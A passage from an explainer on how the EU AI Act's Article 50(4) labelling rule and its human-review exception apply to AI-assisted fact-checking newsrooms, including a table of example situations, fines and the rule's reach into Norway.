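Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. These matters include politics, public services and health, so the rule covers most subjects that fact-checkers write about, though the Act doesn't require their verdicts to be correct.

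Organisations don't have to label the text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text, which must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power in practice. A written policy or a quick approval isn't enough.

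Applied to a fact-checking newsroom, the guidelines would work roughly as follows.

| Situation | Label required under Article 50(4)? |
|---|---|
| AI drafts a fact-check, and an editor responsible for publication checks its facts and sources | No |
| AI drafts it, another AI system edits it, and a person corrects only the grammar | Yes |
| An editor approves it, and AI then makes substantive changes | Yes |
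| AI summarises a journalist's fact-check, and the newsroom publishes the summary unreviewed | Yes |
| A chatbot gives a news summary that only the person who asked can see | No |

The second row matters for any newsroom that wants to screen an agent's output with another model. VG's second model may save its journalists time, but only the human checks can satisfy the exception. A newsroom that published Caulfield's 82 checks without labels would need a person to examine the substance of each one. If it labelled them, it could publish them unreviewed without breaking this rule, but it would still be responsible for any errors.

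The last row covers private answers, like those NewsGuard AI gives its subscribers, but not Grok's replies under public posts, which anyone on X can read. A separate part of Article 50 requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publication. An individual, an editorial board or a publishing company can hold it, and the European Commission says readers should be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, when a journalist uses AI under an employer's instructions and control, the employer has the duty to label and the journalist has no separate one. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, though authorities can consider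 a smaller company's size.

Norway isn't in the European Union. Patron says the rules will reach Norwegian newsrooms through the European Economic Area agreement and a national law that the government is still preparing, so their timing and details depend on Norwegian law.

Under the exception, if an editor has properly reviewed a fact-check drafted by AI, readers may never learn that AI drafted it. Patron argues that readers deserve more than the legal minimum. He recommends a permanent page explaining which tasks a newsroom gives to AI, how staff check the results and where readers can report errors. He would also label individual stories when AI has done more than polish the language, for example by translating them.
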